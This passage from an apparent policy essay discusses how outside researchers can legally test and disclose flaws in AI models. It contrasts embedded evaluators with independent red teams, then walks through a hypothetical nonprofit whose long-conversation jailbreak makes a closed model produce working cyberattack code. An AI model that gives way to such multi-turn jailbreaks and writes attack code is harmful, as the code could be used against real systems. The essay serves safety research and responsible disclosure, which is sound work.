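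Selected evaluators are therefore a poor substitute for general access, and Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot supplant other public oversight. Embedded evaluators examine training and internal use, while independent researchers are better at finding unexpected faults in products that millions of people already use. A company that can host six evaluators for months can also add a clause to its terms of service that protects academic red teams. The danger for small groups is that lawmakers will assume that embedded programmes have solved the problem. The proposals in Congress, which rely on licensed verifiers or government evaluators, already tend in that direction.

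### A nonprofit with a flaw to publish

Suppose a four-person nonprofit tests a closed model through an ordinary API account. It finds that after a long conversation in a certain style, the model writes working code for a cyberattack in about a third of attempts. The nonprofit wants to publish, but the company's terms forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

Sending the prompts probably broke no federal law. In the Copyright Office's view, they do not violate section 1201, and the account was valid, so a CFAA claim would be weak after *Van Buren*. The nonprofit did break its contract. A lawsuit is unlikely, but the company could close the account at any time, so the team should save its records of the conversations, the exact model version and the scores before it tells anyone.

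The nonprofit should then read the company's disclosure policy. If the policy protects safety research, following its rules is the cheapest legal protection available. If it covers only security, the nonprofit can argue that a model that writes attack code is a security problem, and ask for written confirmation before sending the details. It should be careful about claiming a reward, because some reward programmes forbid participants to publish without permission, and the right to publish is worth more than a few thousand dollars.

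Next the team should propose a publication date. If it reports the flaw on 1 March 2027, the usual 90 days would end on 30 May, and the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice would end on 12 April. The nonprofit probably can't insist on the earlier date, since the company never accepted it as an evaluator, but it can point out that a signatory has agreed to that limit for other evaluators. If the company fixes the flaw sooner, the team gains nothing by waiting to publish.

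The company may instead ask for an indefinite delay. Unless the nonprofit has promised confidentiality, it can refuse, though it may then lose its account and any protection under the disclosure policy. A reasonable compromise is to publish the success rate, the general method and the company's response, but withhold the prompts that produce the worst code. If the team has a foreign member, it should check the export rules first, because withheld details can lose the protection given to published research.

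The nonprofit should also try the attack on an open-weight model. If it works there, other developers need a warning, and the team has a version of the experiment that no company can stop. The nonprofit can also send its evidence to the EU's AI Office, which could use Article 92 to examine the original model more closely than the nonprofit could. Because the flaw has hurt nobody, it is probably not a critical safety incident under the American state laws.

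If the company bans the team anyway, the team should appeal and ask a university group to repeat the test independently. It should not open a new account after an explicit order to stay away. The ban would not prevent the team from publishing what it already has. Transluce has much better access to OpenAI's models, but if it found the same flaw in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.
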